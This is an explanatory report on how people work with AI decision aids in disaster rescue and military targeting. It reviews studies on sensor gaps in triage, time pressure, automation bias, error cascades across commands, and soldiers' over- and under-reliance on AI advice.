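STEADFAST, a project partly funded by the Dutch Research Council, develops and tests teams of people and drone swarms for soldiers and first responders. This includes work on interfaces and on swarms that take over tasks when the operator is overloaded. In the project's November 2026 report on its ethical and social aspects, Longo examines a swarm on three levels. The interface is what the operator sees and can do. The organization, which Longo calls the "infrastructure", consists of roles, procedures, training and records. Public assumptions, or the "imaginary", are shared ideas about what a crisis is and what it justifies, including those built into law and policy.

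Longo's main claim is that problems move between these levels, so a remedy at only one will fail. In remote triage, the main example, the interface shows a casualty with a category and a confidence score, but that score can't show whether the sensor had a clear view or one obscured by blood and dust. The organization then builds its routine around that screen, and its log records that an operator approved the category, but not how uncertain it was. If the person dies, the log makes the operator appear responsible. Over time, the public and the rescue services may assume that anyone who needs help will appear on the map. People under debris, indoors or out of sensor range are then missing from the rescue queue, and eventually from the public account of the disaster.

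The harm from missing sensor readings depends on which patients they affect. Suppose that 30 people are hurt, six of them critically, and the sensors get no reading from ten of the 30. Random failures would leave about two of the six critical patients without a reading, but the number is probably higher because heavy bleeding, dirt and rubble interfere with the cameras and are more common around the badly hurt. Software that puts people without a reading at the bottom of the list would rank these patients below someone with a sprained wrist.

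A better display could mark areas that no sensor has covered, so that nobody mistakes an unsearched room for an empty one. This helps little if the organization still counts only approvals. Longo therefore also wants logs of what the operator could have known and public reports on what the system could not detect. Some designers have built similar caution into triage categories. One aerial system has a separate "violet" category for people who may be dead, because its designers considered it unethical to declare death from a distance.

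Longo's report reviews other people's research, and the triage case is an argument rather than a record of a real event. The results of DARPA's final partly contradict that argument. The two medics without robots missed about half the casualties, so people are also overlooked when no software is involved. A good search system could miss far fewer people, but rescuers may stop looking for the rest because a map full of pins looks complete. Nobody seems to have tested this, although it would be easy to hide a few casualties from the robots in an exercise and compare how often medics with and without tablets find them.

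### Rescue and war compared

| | Disaster response | War |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Usually none; weather, damage and weak connections spoil the data by accident | An enemy hides, sets out decoys, jams radios and may plant false data |
| False alarm | A crew searches an empty building while someone waits elsewhere | An attack may kill civilians or friendly troops |
| Miss | An injured person gets no help | An enemy escapes or strikes first |
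| Reversibility | A crew can turn around, but it cannot recover the lost time | A commander can redirect a scout drone, but cannot undo a strike |
| Training data | Few disasters, labels based on pictures, healthy actors | Often secret, and out of date once the enemy changes its methods |
| Legal duties | Mainly national law on emergency services, medical care and privacy | The law of armed conflict, including the duty to tell civilians from fighters |

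The costs of the two errors determine how sure someone should be before acting. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is correct, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting is the better choice when:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a survivor is 50 times as bad as searching an empty building, a crew should respond to any alert with more than about a 2% chance of being right. If hitting the wrong vehicle is nine times as bad as letting an enemy vehicle go, a strike requires at least a 90% chance that the target is an enemy vehicle. So it may be sensible for a rescuer to act on alerts that are usually wrong, but a soldier who did the same could kill many people by mistake.

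Both examples have exceptions. When crews are scarce, any wasted search may lead to a death somewhere else, which raises *F*. For a ship's crew facing a possible missile, both errors could be disastrous, since overlooking a real missile could sink the ship and a false alarm could lead the crew to shoot down an airliner.

Some mistakes in disaster response, like some in war, cannot be undone. The owners in Lake Charles could not get their houses back, and a patient put in the wrong triage category may die after waiting too long for treatment.

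The legal duties in disaster response and war are most alike in triage. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order of treatment, whichever side the wounded person fought for. A military triage aid that gave its own side's wounded priority would break that rule. Other laws treat the two settings more differently. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats emergency triage as a high-risk use but exempts systems used only for military purposes.

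### How far the findings carry over

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviewed research from fields including health care, journalism and defense and found the same groups of problems in how people use AI, among them misplaced trust and loss of skill. These problems are therefore likely in both disaster response and war. But the review does not treat disaster response separately or measure whether an effect found in one field is as strong in another.

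The rule about whom to follow in a disagreement also applies in disaster response, but the accuracy figures it relies on do not carry over from military exercises. DART's two scores in 2025 both came from military scenarios, yet one was almost three times the other. If results vary that much within one setting, a figure from one exercise is a poor guide to the next, whether civil or military.

Experiments on wrong advice, like the one with the cadets, apply best to urgent choices such as triage and less well to damage maps, which people usually have time to check. They also leave out errors of omission, which rescuers should worry about most, because a person the software never flags may die, while a false alarm in a search usually wastes time.

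Escalation is mostly a military problem. Vuletić (2026), in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, describes how an enemy could slightly distort the data going into a detection system and trigger a defensive reaction, which could then spread through connected systems before anyone noticed. The argument is theoretical and offers no new data. An error can also spread through a shared disaster map, but a flood involves no enemy who could plant the error or retaliate. Tests in disasters therefore show little about how an AI tool, or the people using it, will cope with deliberate deception.

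### When data and categories move between the two

DARPA has paid for much of this rescue technology with both rescue and military uses in mind. At an earlier DARPA contest, whose stated aim was to rescue people trapped underground, robots searched the basement levels of an unfinished nuclear plant for phones, backpacks and heated manikins. Defense News' *The trouble when military robots go underground* (2020) points out that the same abilities could help infantry find enemies in tunnels. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, American soldiers had a robot ready outside his tunnel, though they did not use it.

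RoboScout may soon move the same way. According to Tucker, the Air Force Research Laboratory is in contract talks with the team's leader about a similar system to find and assess airmen in war zones who may have been exposed to dangerous chemicals. This is still medical work, and it would keep medics out of danger. But a camera that detects body heat only registers a person, and software or a human later adds a label such as "victim" or "enemy", so the detector would need very little change to search for targets.

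When a military unit adopts rescue software, the alert threshold may carry over. A developer who sets a detector to catch every possible survivor will accept many false alarms. If the unit then uses it to look for fighters without changing that setting, it will flag many people who are not fighters. The unit may also trust the system more than it should because of its good record in rescue.

Longo is more concerned that categories can change meaning. A system that identifies vulnerable people could later flag "suspicious" behavior, and flood maps could be used for border surveillance. Technology also moves from war to civilian life, as when police adopt military drones for urban emergencies. Longo adds that talk of saving lives can make critics of a drone program look like opponents of rescue, even if they only object to what happens to the data afterwards.

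Military and disaster uses can also overlap in a single operation. Soldiers often help after disasters by flying helicopters, clearing roads and treating the injured, and they may bring drones and software designed for combat. The software could then flag a group of people moving through a flooded town at night as a possible threat when they are only looking for higher ground. Longo's questions for developers include which labels the screen uses for people, who defines them, and how a system meant to find both "victims" and "enemy forces" distinguishes between them. A rescue service could ask for the answers before the soldiers arrive and insist that they switch off any labels it does not need.

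## What does time pressure do to people who use a decision aid?

People with less time usually check less evidence before they accept or reject a decision aid's answer. Whether their decisions get worse depends on how good the aid is and how much hurrying harms their own judgement. The size of the effect varies between experiments, few of which tested soldiers or rescuers.

### How checking shrinks

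Suppose software has labelled a truck as a missile launcher, and an officer has to approve or refuse a strike on it. With half an hour, the officer can compare several images, find out where the truck has been and ask whether civilians are nearby, but with one minute, the officer has to skip most of these checks. According to *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), people commonly cope with time pressure by working faster, filtering out the details that seem least important, or skipping whole parts of the information. As the deadline gets tighter, they rely less on speed alone.

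Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured this loss of checking directly. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants saw only the parts of an X-ray picture that they uncovered with the mouse. Under higher time pressure, they uncovered less of the pictures that contained no target. Their overall accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 90.4% for people with more time. Misses rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by only 4.0, which makes sense if people stop looking early.

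People who are short of time use the aid's answer in place of their own analysis. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, explain this through anchoring, people's tendency to start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes effort, and people in a hurry stop sooner, so their final answer stays closer to the first one. An officer who sees "missile launcher" on the screen before looking at the truck starts from that label. The label is also easier to see than the reasons to doubt it, which the officer has to look for.

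In the end the officer may check only the procedure, for instance that this type of target is on the approved list and that the right people have signed, while nobody asks whether the truck is really a launcher. Vuletić calls this "procedural validation".

Cummings warned in a 2004 paper, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, that short deadlines can make automation bias worse. She advised against high levels of automation in military command, where conditions keep changing and no aid is perfectly reliable.

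### Where the pressure comes from

Sometimes the event determines how long people have to decide, and nobody can extend that time. A nuclear missile, for example, usually hits its target less than 30 minutes after launch.

The number of recommendations can also create pressure, even if none of them is urgent. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, expect this in fighter aircraft that fly with AI-enabled drones, because the drones will propose targets faster and crews will have to decide more often with no extra time to think. In a virtual-reality test, 40 military aircrew flew a low-altitude route and had to judge a statement about a target's position every 90 seconds, with at most ten seconds to answer. Half of the statements were true, and the crews got about half of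 the answers wrong, which is no better than guessing. Everyone had the same time limit, however, so the test cannot show how many of the errors the limit caused. The crews were also flying an aircraft and doing an unfamiliar task, and those who practised it made far fewer errors the next day.

The third source of time pressure is a tempo that commanders choose. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls this "induced" rather than inherent scarcity of time. A long list of targets hurries reviewers only if someone insists that they clear it, whether by setting a quota or by judging staff on how many targets they produce. An anonymous source quoted in press reports said staff were judged this way in Israeli targeting in Gaza. Amoroso and colleagues also point out that officers have an incentive to go along with the software,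 because they can blame it if it is wrong but will take the blame personally if they wrongly override it. This kind of pressure is the hardest to excuse because commanders could remove much of it with an order.

### What the experiments found

In Boussemart and colleagues' experiment, 16 people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had five minutes to match missiles to missions by hand or with an automatic tool. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, which left 90 seconds to make a new plan. The odds that participants would use the tool doubled under high pressure, with a plausible range of about 1.2 to 3.4 times. The researchers also tracked how participants worked, using three sequences of actions that made up about 85% of what they did. They found no significant change, but with only 16 participants they could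 have missed a modest one.

Using the tool more was not necessarily a mistake, because its plans always met the fixed requirements, even if they were seldom the best possible. The best result under pressure came from a participant who accepted the tool's plan and then changed the assignment of two missiles. Time pressure can also cause under-reliance. Several other participants said afterwards that they should have used the tool but had been under too much pressure to think clearly.

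Swaroop and colleagues tested people on logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. The aid recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a poorer but workable one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some puzzles had an on-screen timer to encourage people to finish within a minute. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the advice before answering followed poor or wrong advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, 316 people worked either with timers throughout or with none, and those with timers over-relied significantly more on advice they saw before answering.

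The researchers think the mismatch arose because people who had worked against the clock kept rushing after the timers disappeared. If this carries over to real work, a unit that has had a frantic night may keep approving targets too quickly the next morning. But that is a guess, because the puzzles lasted only 20 minutes in all. The measure is also a little harsh, because someone short of time may sensibly settle for a medicine that works.

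Experts are affected too, though not by much. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. If *I* is the expert's first estimate, *A* the AI's estimate and *F* the expert's final one, then:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

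The score is 0 if the expert ignores the AI and 1 if the expert adopts its answer. It averaged 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one. At these averages, an expert whose first answer was 20% and who then saw an AI answer of 40% would give a final answer of 29.6% without the time limit and 30.8% with it.

In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time limits did not make this more frequent, but they made the resulting errors larger. The formula counts any change, even one away from the AI's answer, so the score would also rise if hurried experts were simply less consistent. But in a separate statistical model that accounted for the direction of change, experts also gave the AI's answer more weight under time pressure.

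Tatasciore and Loft (2024) studied the task closest to a drone operator's in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice, and they judged the advice less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25. Showing more of the aid's reasoning helped in general but did not remove the effect of the shorter limit. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that people under time pressure relied more on an AI's advice and used it less appropriately. However, Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an aid when time was short, and they suspect that the effect depends on the task.

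The evidence from soldiers is thin. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 Belgian cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide on simulated drone strikes, with or without AI advice. Only the type of scenario significantly affected how often they attacked. Participants felt slightly less responsible under the shorter limit, with an average rating of 70.8 against 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100. AI advice lowered the rating more, from 75.2 to 69.1. The researchers link the effect of time pressure to over-reliance, but a person can feel less responsible and still reject bad advice. They did not report how often participants followed wrong recommendations, which would measure over-reliance more directly.

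Extra time is not a complete solution either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer rejected more of an AI's wrong advice, but also more of its correct advice. They relied on the AI less, but were not clearly better at telling good advice from bad. The extra time may not have caused this difference, since people may have taken longer on harder cases.

### When relying more is the right response

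If time pressure makes people less accurate but doesn't affect the aid, they should follow the aid more often. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) report data that can be used to test this. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered, saw a facial recognition system's answer, and then answered again. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

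Participants working alone were right in about 68% of cases when they had ten seconds and 63% when they had two. With the system's help, they were right in 79.8% and 77.6% of cases, so the shorter time limit lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points instead of about 5. They changed their answer in 14.8% of cases with ten seconds and 17.7% with two.

If the participants' errors were independent of the system's, they would have disagreed with it in about 35% of cases with ten seconds and 39% with two, and the system would have been right in more than 85% of those disagreements. Participants switched to the system's answer in fewer than half of them at either speed, although they would have done better to switch every time. Much of the extra switching with two seconds came from having more disagreements, and it moved people slightly closer to calibrated reliance.

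The system's mistakes are worrying because participants' accuracy dropped after they saw a wrong verdict, by 44% when they had two seconds and by 31% when they had ten. The difference between the two speeds was not statistically significant, but the system made only two mistakes at each speed, so the experiment was unlikely to detect one. Hua and colleagues also describe an earlier medical search experiment, Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. Hurried participants with an aid searched the images less, but a highly reliable aid offset the harm that time pressure did to their accuracy.

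In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone task. Time pressure made them depend more on the aid, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), the benefit is also greater for targets that are hard to find. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might be used to stop people from ignoring very reliable aids. That would be risky in the field, where an aid's accuracy can drop without warning.

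### A time budget for review

Commanders can work out in advance how much time a list of recommendations leaves for checking:

minutes per recommendation = reviewers on duty × minutes on duty / recommendations

Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours and 20 reviewers are on duty throughout. Together they have 28,800 minutes, or 28.8 minutes for each recommendation. The number of reviewers is illustrative.

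| Situation | Minutes for each recommendation |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers on duty for all 24 hours | 28.8 |
| Two of the 20 must check each recommendation separately | 14.4 |
| 20 people in total, each working an eight-hour shift | 9.6 |
| All 20 on duty, but half of the recommendations arrive within four hours | 9.6 during those hours |

Spending an hour on each recommendation would require about 42 reviewers on duty at all times, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. These figures assume that reviewers never stop to eat, take a call or wait for a new image. If they spend 70% of their time on checks, the 28.8 minutes fall to about 20.

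If 20 reviewers spend an hour on each check, they can review 480 of 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, leaving 520 unchecked. The commander can then add staff, shorten the checks or not act on the rest. In war, leaving a target alone is often acceptable. In a rescue, some of the 520 may be roofs with people on them, so checking all 1,000 quickly could be better than checking about half carefully.

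An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. They could spend five minutes on an empty depot and two hours on an apartment block, which would be wiser than half an hour on each. But they need a way to tell hard cases from easy ones, and if they use the aid's own confidence score for that, they are relying on the aid again.

### When errors spread faster than people can check

A mistake made in a hurry may spread beyond the person who made it. Vuletić gives the example of software that combines intelligence from several sources and labels an ambiguous signal as hostile movement. Several levels of command see the label on shared screens, and each takes it as a starting point and may act on it before anyone asks how weak the original signal was. Vuletić draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious failures are bound to happen in complex systems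 whose parts affect one another with little slack.

The faster headquarters pass on a mistaken report, the more of them act on it before anyone discovers the mistake. Suppose discovery takes three hours. By then, three headquarters will have acted on the report if each passes it on after an hour, and 18 if each passes it on after ten minutes.

Having several headquarters check the same report may not help much. If four of them each had an even chance of catching an error independently, it would get past all four only about 6% of the time. If the last three merely confirmed that the first had approved the report, the error would get through half the time. Vuletić therefore wants armed forces to value delay, duplication and friction in a crisis, even though these usually look inefficient.

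Nobody has yet tested this conceptual argument. One objection is that the links that spread an error quickly can spread the correction just as quickly. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether anyone has time to look for errors. An exercise could measure this by planting a false report and recording how far it spreads before someone withdraws it.

### More targets, all of them lawful

Hiring more reviewers solves only part of the problem, because a force that can check more targets can also attack more of them. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) presents an argument that Shereshevsky developed with fellow legal scholar Yuval Shany about what happens if every recommendation is accurate and lawful.

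The law of armed conflict permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require them. Armed forces have always left many lawful targets alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they could not find and attack them all. Software makes it easier to find them. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day, or 18,250 in a year. As capacity grows, a force can come closer to carrying out every attack the law permits.

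The law also limits civilian harm in each attack separately, by forbidding harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If each strike lawfully causes one civilian death and the force attacks everything on the list, the slower process leads to 100 deaths a year and the faster one to 18,250. Giving reviewers more time for each target would not change the total, because they have made no mistakes.

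The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says. A shortage of aircraft or ammunition may still keep a force from striking every target on its list. AI could also reduce harm by helping to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. And a force in a bitter urban war might cause just as much destruction without the software; testing that requires evidence from real conflicts. Such systems reportedly played a central role in the strikes on Iran, so there may be more evidence to study. Even so, the argument shows why the share of correct approvals is not a sufficient measure of restraint.

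### When waiting costs lives

Delay can also kill people. A commander who delays a strike on a rocket launcher may give its crew time to fire, and a rescue team that spends ten minutes confirming a report leaves a trapped person under the rubble ten minutes longer. A check is worth making only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes.

Suppose a check lowers the chance of sending a crew to the wrong building from 20% to 10%, and a wrong trip wastes an hour. On average the check saves six minutes, so the dispatcher should do it if it takes two minutes and skip it if it takes ten. A strike on a fixed building is different, because waiting an hour may do little harm, while a mistake could kill everyone inside.

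Supporters of AI in nuclear early warning hope that it will escape this trade-off, since faster processing of sensor data should give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt it. Even a very accurate detector may occasionally report missiles that do not exist, and because a false alarm could start a nuclear war, someone has to verify every warning. It is often unclear how the software reached its answer, so verifying a warning may take at least as much time as the software saved. They measure neither the time saved nor the time spent verifying, but their objection is convincing where one false alarm could be catastrophic. It is much weaker when the next step is to send a drone to look at a rooftop, because rescuers can send it at once and use the flight to check the alert.

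## Do soldiers trust AI advice too much or too little?

In experiments, soldiers and officer trainees have trusted AI advice both too much and too little, and the results conflict on which is more common. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what participants could see for themselves and in what researchers counted as trust.

### A little knowledge of AI

The largest experiment, in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person completed the aircraft task that the West Point cadets later took, with ten aircraft. The recommendations came from either an AI or a human analyst and were right half the time, at random. Participants knew only whether the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

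The researchers scored each person's AI background from two quiz questions, how much the person had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after 20% of AI recommendations. The rate rose to 25% further up the scale and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They argue that beginners avoid AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts rely on it about as much as they should.

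The curve alone cannot show this, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A low rate could reflect aversion or good judgment, and Horowitz and Kahn attribute it to aversion in beginners and good judgment in experts. The 16% also seems to be the rate for a perfect score, which nobody in the sample had. At the highest actual score, the published coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for beginners.

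A smaller analysis of people who had done badly in the practice rounds supports the theory better. Among changes that either corrected or introduced a mistake, the share that corrected one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased, so people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow it.

People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer after more than 25% of AI recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. When advisers were described as extensively tested, people followed a human more than an AI, but when advisers were described as still in testing, people followed the AI more. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect a half-trained algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a half-trained analyst.

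### Cadets and civilians on the same test

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect soldiers to do this task differently from the public. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing their 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which people had enough visual information to find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians.

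The paper also reports higher figures of 8.3% and 18.2%. These come from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the groups, and cover only trials in which the AI's advice was wrong. The lower figures count the same kind of mistake as a share of all trials with AI advice, including those with correct advice, where the mistake was impossible. About half of the advice was wrong, so excluding the trials with correct advice roughly doubles the rate. The higher figures are the better guide to how often wrong advice misled people.

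The difference between the groups is large, but its cause is less clear. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that most people would still count as beginners. That is plausible for identifying aircraft, but less so for deciding whether to believe an algorithm. The civilians also came from nine countries, and 43% were men, compared with 72% of the cadets.

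The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% right in practice against 52%, and had seen their own scores. Someone who knows they are good at identifying aircraft has good reason to ignore contrary advice. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower after the regression adjusted for practice scores. But five practice rounds give only a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the effect of skill.

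The earlier survey would suggest knowledge of AI as the explanation, and the cadets did have more of it. About 14% of them answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 25 of the 9,000 people surveyed (about 0.3%). In the regression, however, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, perhaps because the regression assumed a straight-line relationship, while the earlier survey had found a curved one.

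Civilians were also more likely than cadets to think AI more accurate than humans. Those who thought so outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points among civilians, but were outnumbered by 7 points among cadets. How much testing the adviser had undergone hardly affected the civilians, while the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was sensible given what the cadets knew, but it could not help them here because both advisers were right only half the time.

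### Were the cadets averse to the software?

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. If these rates are accurate, both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and cadets were about as averse to AI advice as civilians. But the rates seem to include many people who never rejected any advice.

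The researchers defined following the advice as switching to it. Someone who has answered "enemy" and then sees a correct recommendation of "enemy" cannot switch, so they should not count as averse to the advice. The paper describes the analysis as covering only advice that contradicted the first answer, but judging by the number of trials, it probably covered all AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI, so about 524 trials would have included AI advice. The analysis has 516, about twice as many as it would have had if it covered only contradictory advice.

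The number of refusals supports the same conclusion. The advice was correct in about 258 of the 516 trials, and the paper counts 229 of these as aversion. A cadet can refuse correct advice only after giving a wrong answer, so the cadets would have had to answer wrongly in 89% of the trials with correct advice.

A rough correction removes the people who probably agreed with the advice already, using each group's accuracy in practice.

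| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with correct AI advice (about half) | 258 | 796 |
| Counted as aversion | 229 | 718 |
| Probably agreed already | 199 | 414 |
| Probably refused the advice | 30 | 304 |
| Refusals as a share of real disagreements | 51% | 80% |

On these numbers, the cadets were both less averse to AI advice and less prone to over-reliance than the civilians. However, the estimate is uncertain. The cadets' refusal rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds if correct advice made up between 48% and 52% of their trials, rather than exactly half. The civilians' accuracy may also have been higher than in practice. If it was 65%, their refusal rate falls to 72%. The correction shows that the published rates of aversion are too high, but it isn't reliable enough to replace them.

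The same correction widens the gap in over-reliance between the cadets and the civilians. Only people who start with the right answer can give it up for a wrong one, and the cadets started with it more often. They gave up about 10% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, while the civilians gave up about 35%, or 28% if their accuracy was 65%.

Calling the remaining refusals a mistake is also questionable. By the rule for disagreements, the cadets did best to ignore an adviser that was right only half the time, even though this sometimes meant refusing correct advice. But they could not have known that ignoring it was best, because the experiment gave them no record of its accuracy.

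### Approving a strike

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system that armed forces use in targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Under the plan described on a University of Haifa project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would assess intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts.

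Participants in the study approved fewer strikes when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations. It is still a good reason to question the assumption, common among legal scholars, that officers will approve whatever the software proposes.

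Comparing approval rates shows whether officers trust an analyst or software more, but not whether they trust either too much or too little. Suppose that 80 of 100 proposed targets are genuine, and that officers approve 70 when an analyst proposes them and 60 when software does. The ten extra refusals would have prevented ten wrongful strikes if the targets were all civilian cars, but let ten rocket launchers escape if they were all launchers. The approval rates would be the same in both cases. Officers could also approve fewer targets from the software than from the analyst and still approve many that they should have refused.

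The larger gap in strikes with high civilian harm can also be explained without any special fear of algorithms, since a decision calls for more certainty when a mistake would do more harm. An officer might believe that analysts are right 95% of the time and the software 88%. For a remote target, where being 80% sure is enough, the officer approves both recommendations. For a target beside an apartment block, where the officer wants to be 90% sure, only the analyst's recommendation passes. A small difference in trust then produces a large difference in approvals. This difference shows aversion to algorithms only if the software is in fact as accurate as the analysts.

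Approval also depends on factors other than the adviser. A commenter on Schneier's post who read the paper reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful toward the enemy approved more strikes. Another reader wonders whether soldiers behave more carefully when researchers are watching. That could lower approvals for both advisers without creating a gap between them, but the overall rates would then be a poor guide to how often soldiers approve strikes in a war.

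Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky conclude that extra detail made people evaluate the software's advice more thoughtfully. The detail might also have made weak recommendations look better founded, and approval rates could not show whether it did.

### Labels that nobody seemed to use

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues directly measured right and wrong decisions by 81 trainee officers. Each trainee played a gunner covering a reconnaissance team with a remote-controlled weapon. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and either clicked to shoot or let the clip run. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of the labels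 were wrong.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes. They also point out that they had warned everyone the labels could be wrong, which may have led people to ignore the labels.

The experiment found no significant difference between correct and wrong labels, but it can rule out only a very large effect, not a moderate one. The trainees made fewer than 1,000 decisions in all, which the researchers analyzed in four separate groups. In one group, the best estimate is that correct labels roughly doubled the odds of a right decision compared with wrong labels. In another, trainees did slightly better with wrong labels. Chance could explain either result.

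The scenes also varied in how much help the trainees needed. In one series, a stranger carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. The published estimates imply that the trainees decided correctly about 95% of the time, so labels could hardly improve their decisions. The other series was much harder. A stranger came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. When it was a camera, even in the clearer footage, the trainees seem to have decided correctly only about 29% of the time and otherwise shot someone who was not a threat.

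A label reading "camera" could have prevented many of those mistakes. If the trainees ignored correct labels because they were sure of what they saw, their under-reliance was dangerous. Dobos and colleagues mention under-reliance as a possible problem, but it looks more serious in the camera scenes than in their overall result.

### Giving way to a random machine

The strongest evidence of over-reliance comes from a drone-strike simulation. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each image marked the people there as enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence, heard a humanlike robot agree or disagree, answered again, and chose whether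 to fire a missile.

The robot gave random answers. In the first experiment, 135 participants identified the target correctly 72.1% of the time before it spoke. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision about the missile in 61.9%. Their accuracy dropped to 53.8%, little better than guessing. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment, with virtual robots that varied in how human they looked, participants also reversed themselves in most cases, and they trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

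The participants did use some judgment. If their first answers were as accurate in these trials as overall, they reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They had also been less confident in the answers they reversed (49 out of 100) than in those they kept (66). People who thought the robot was more intelligent were more likely to change their answers, which suggests that they believed it and were not just being polite.

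Reversing was still a bad policy, since the robot would be right in only about 28% of disagreements. But the participants did not know that its answers were random. The robot had introduced itself as fallible but programmed to process images, so they could reasonably think it might remember eight pictures better than they did. The experiment is good evidence that people will follow a machine whose accuracy they cannot judge. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat one with a known record, and Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real military targeting.

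### Advice on a moral choice

Cadets can also defer to an adviser on questions that have no agreed answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control exercise. The adviser helped with intelligence, threat analysis and checking targets. Afterwards, the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill six million people in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill four million.

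Each cadet chose an option and then received written advice to minimize total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Of the 62 cadets, 30 changed their choice, and overall the choices moved toward the advice. Cadets changed at nearly the same rate whether the advice came from the robot (20 of 41) or the human (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of the 30 who had switched changed their choice again. In the end, 16 were back at their original choice.

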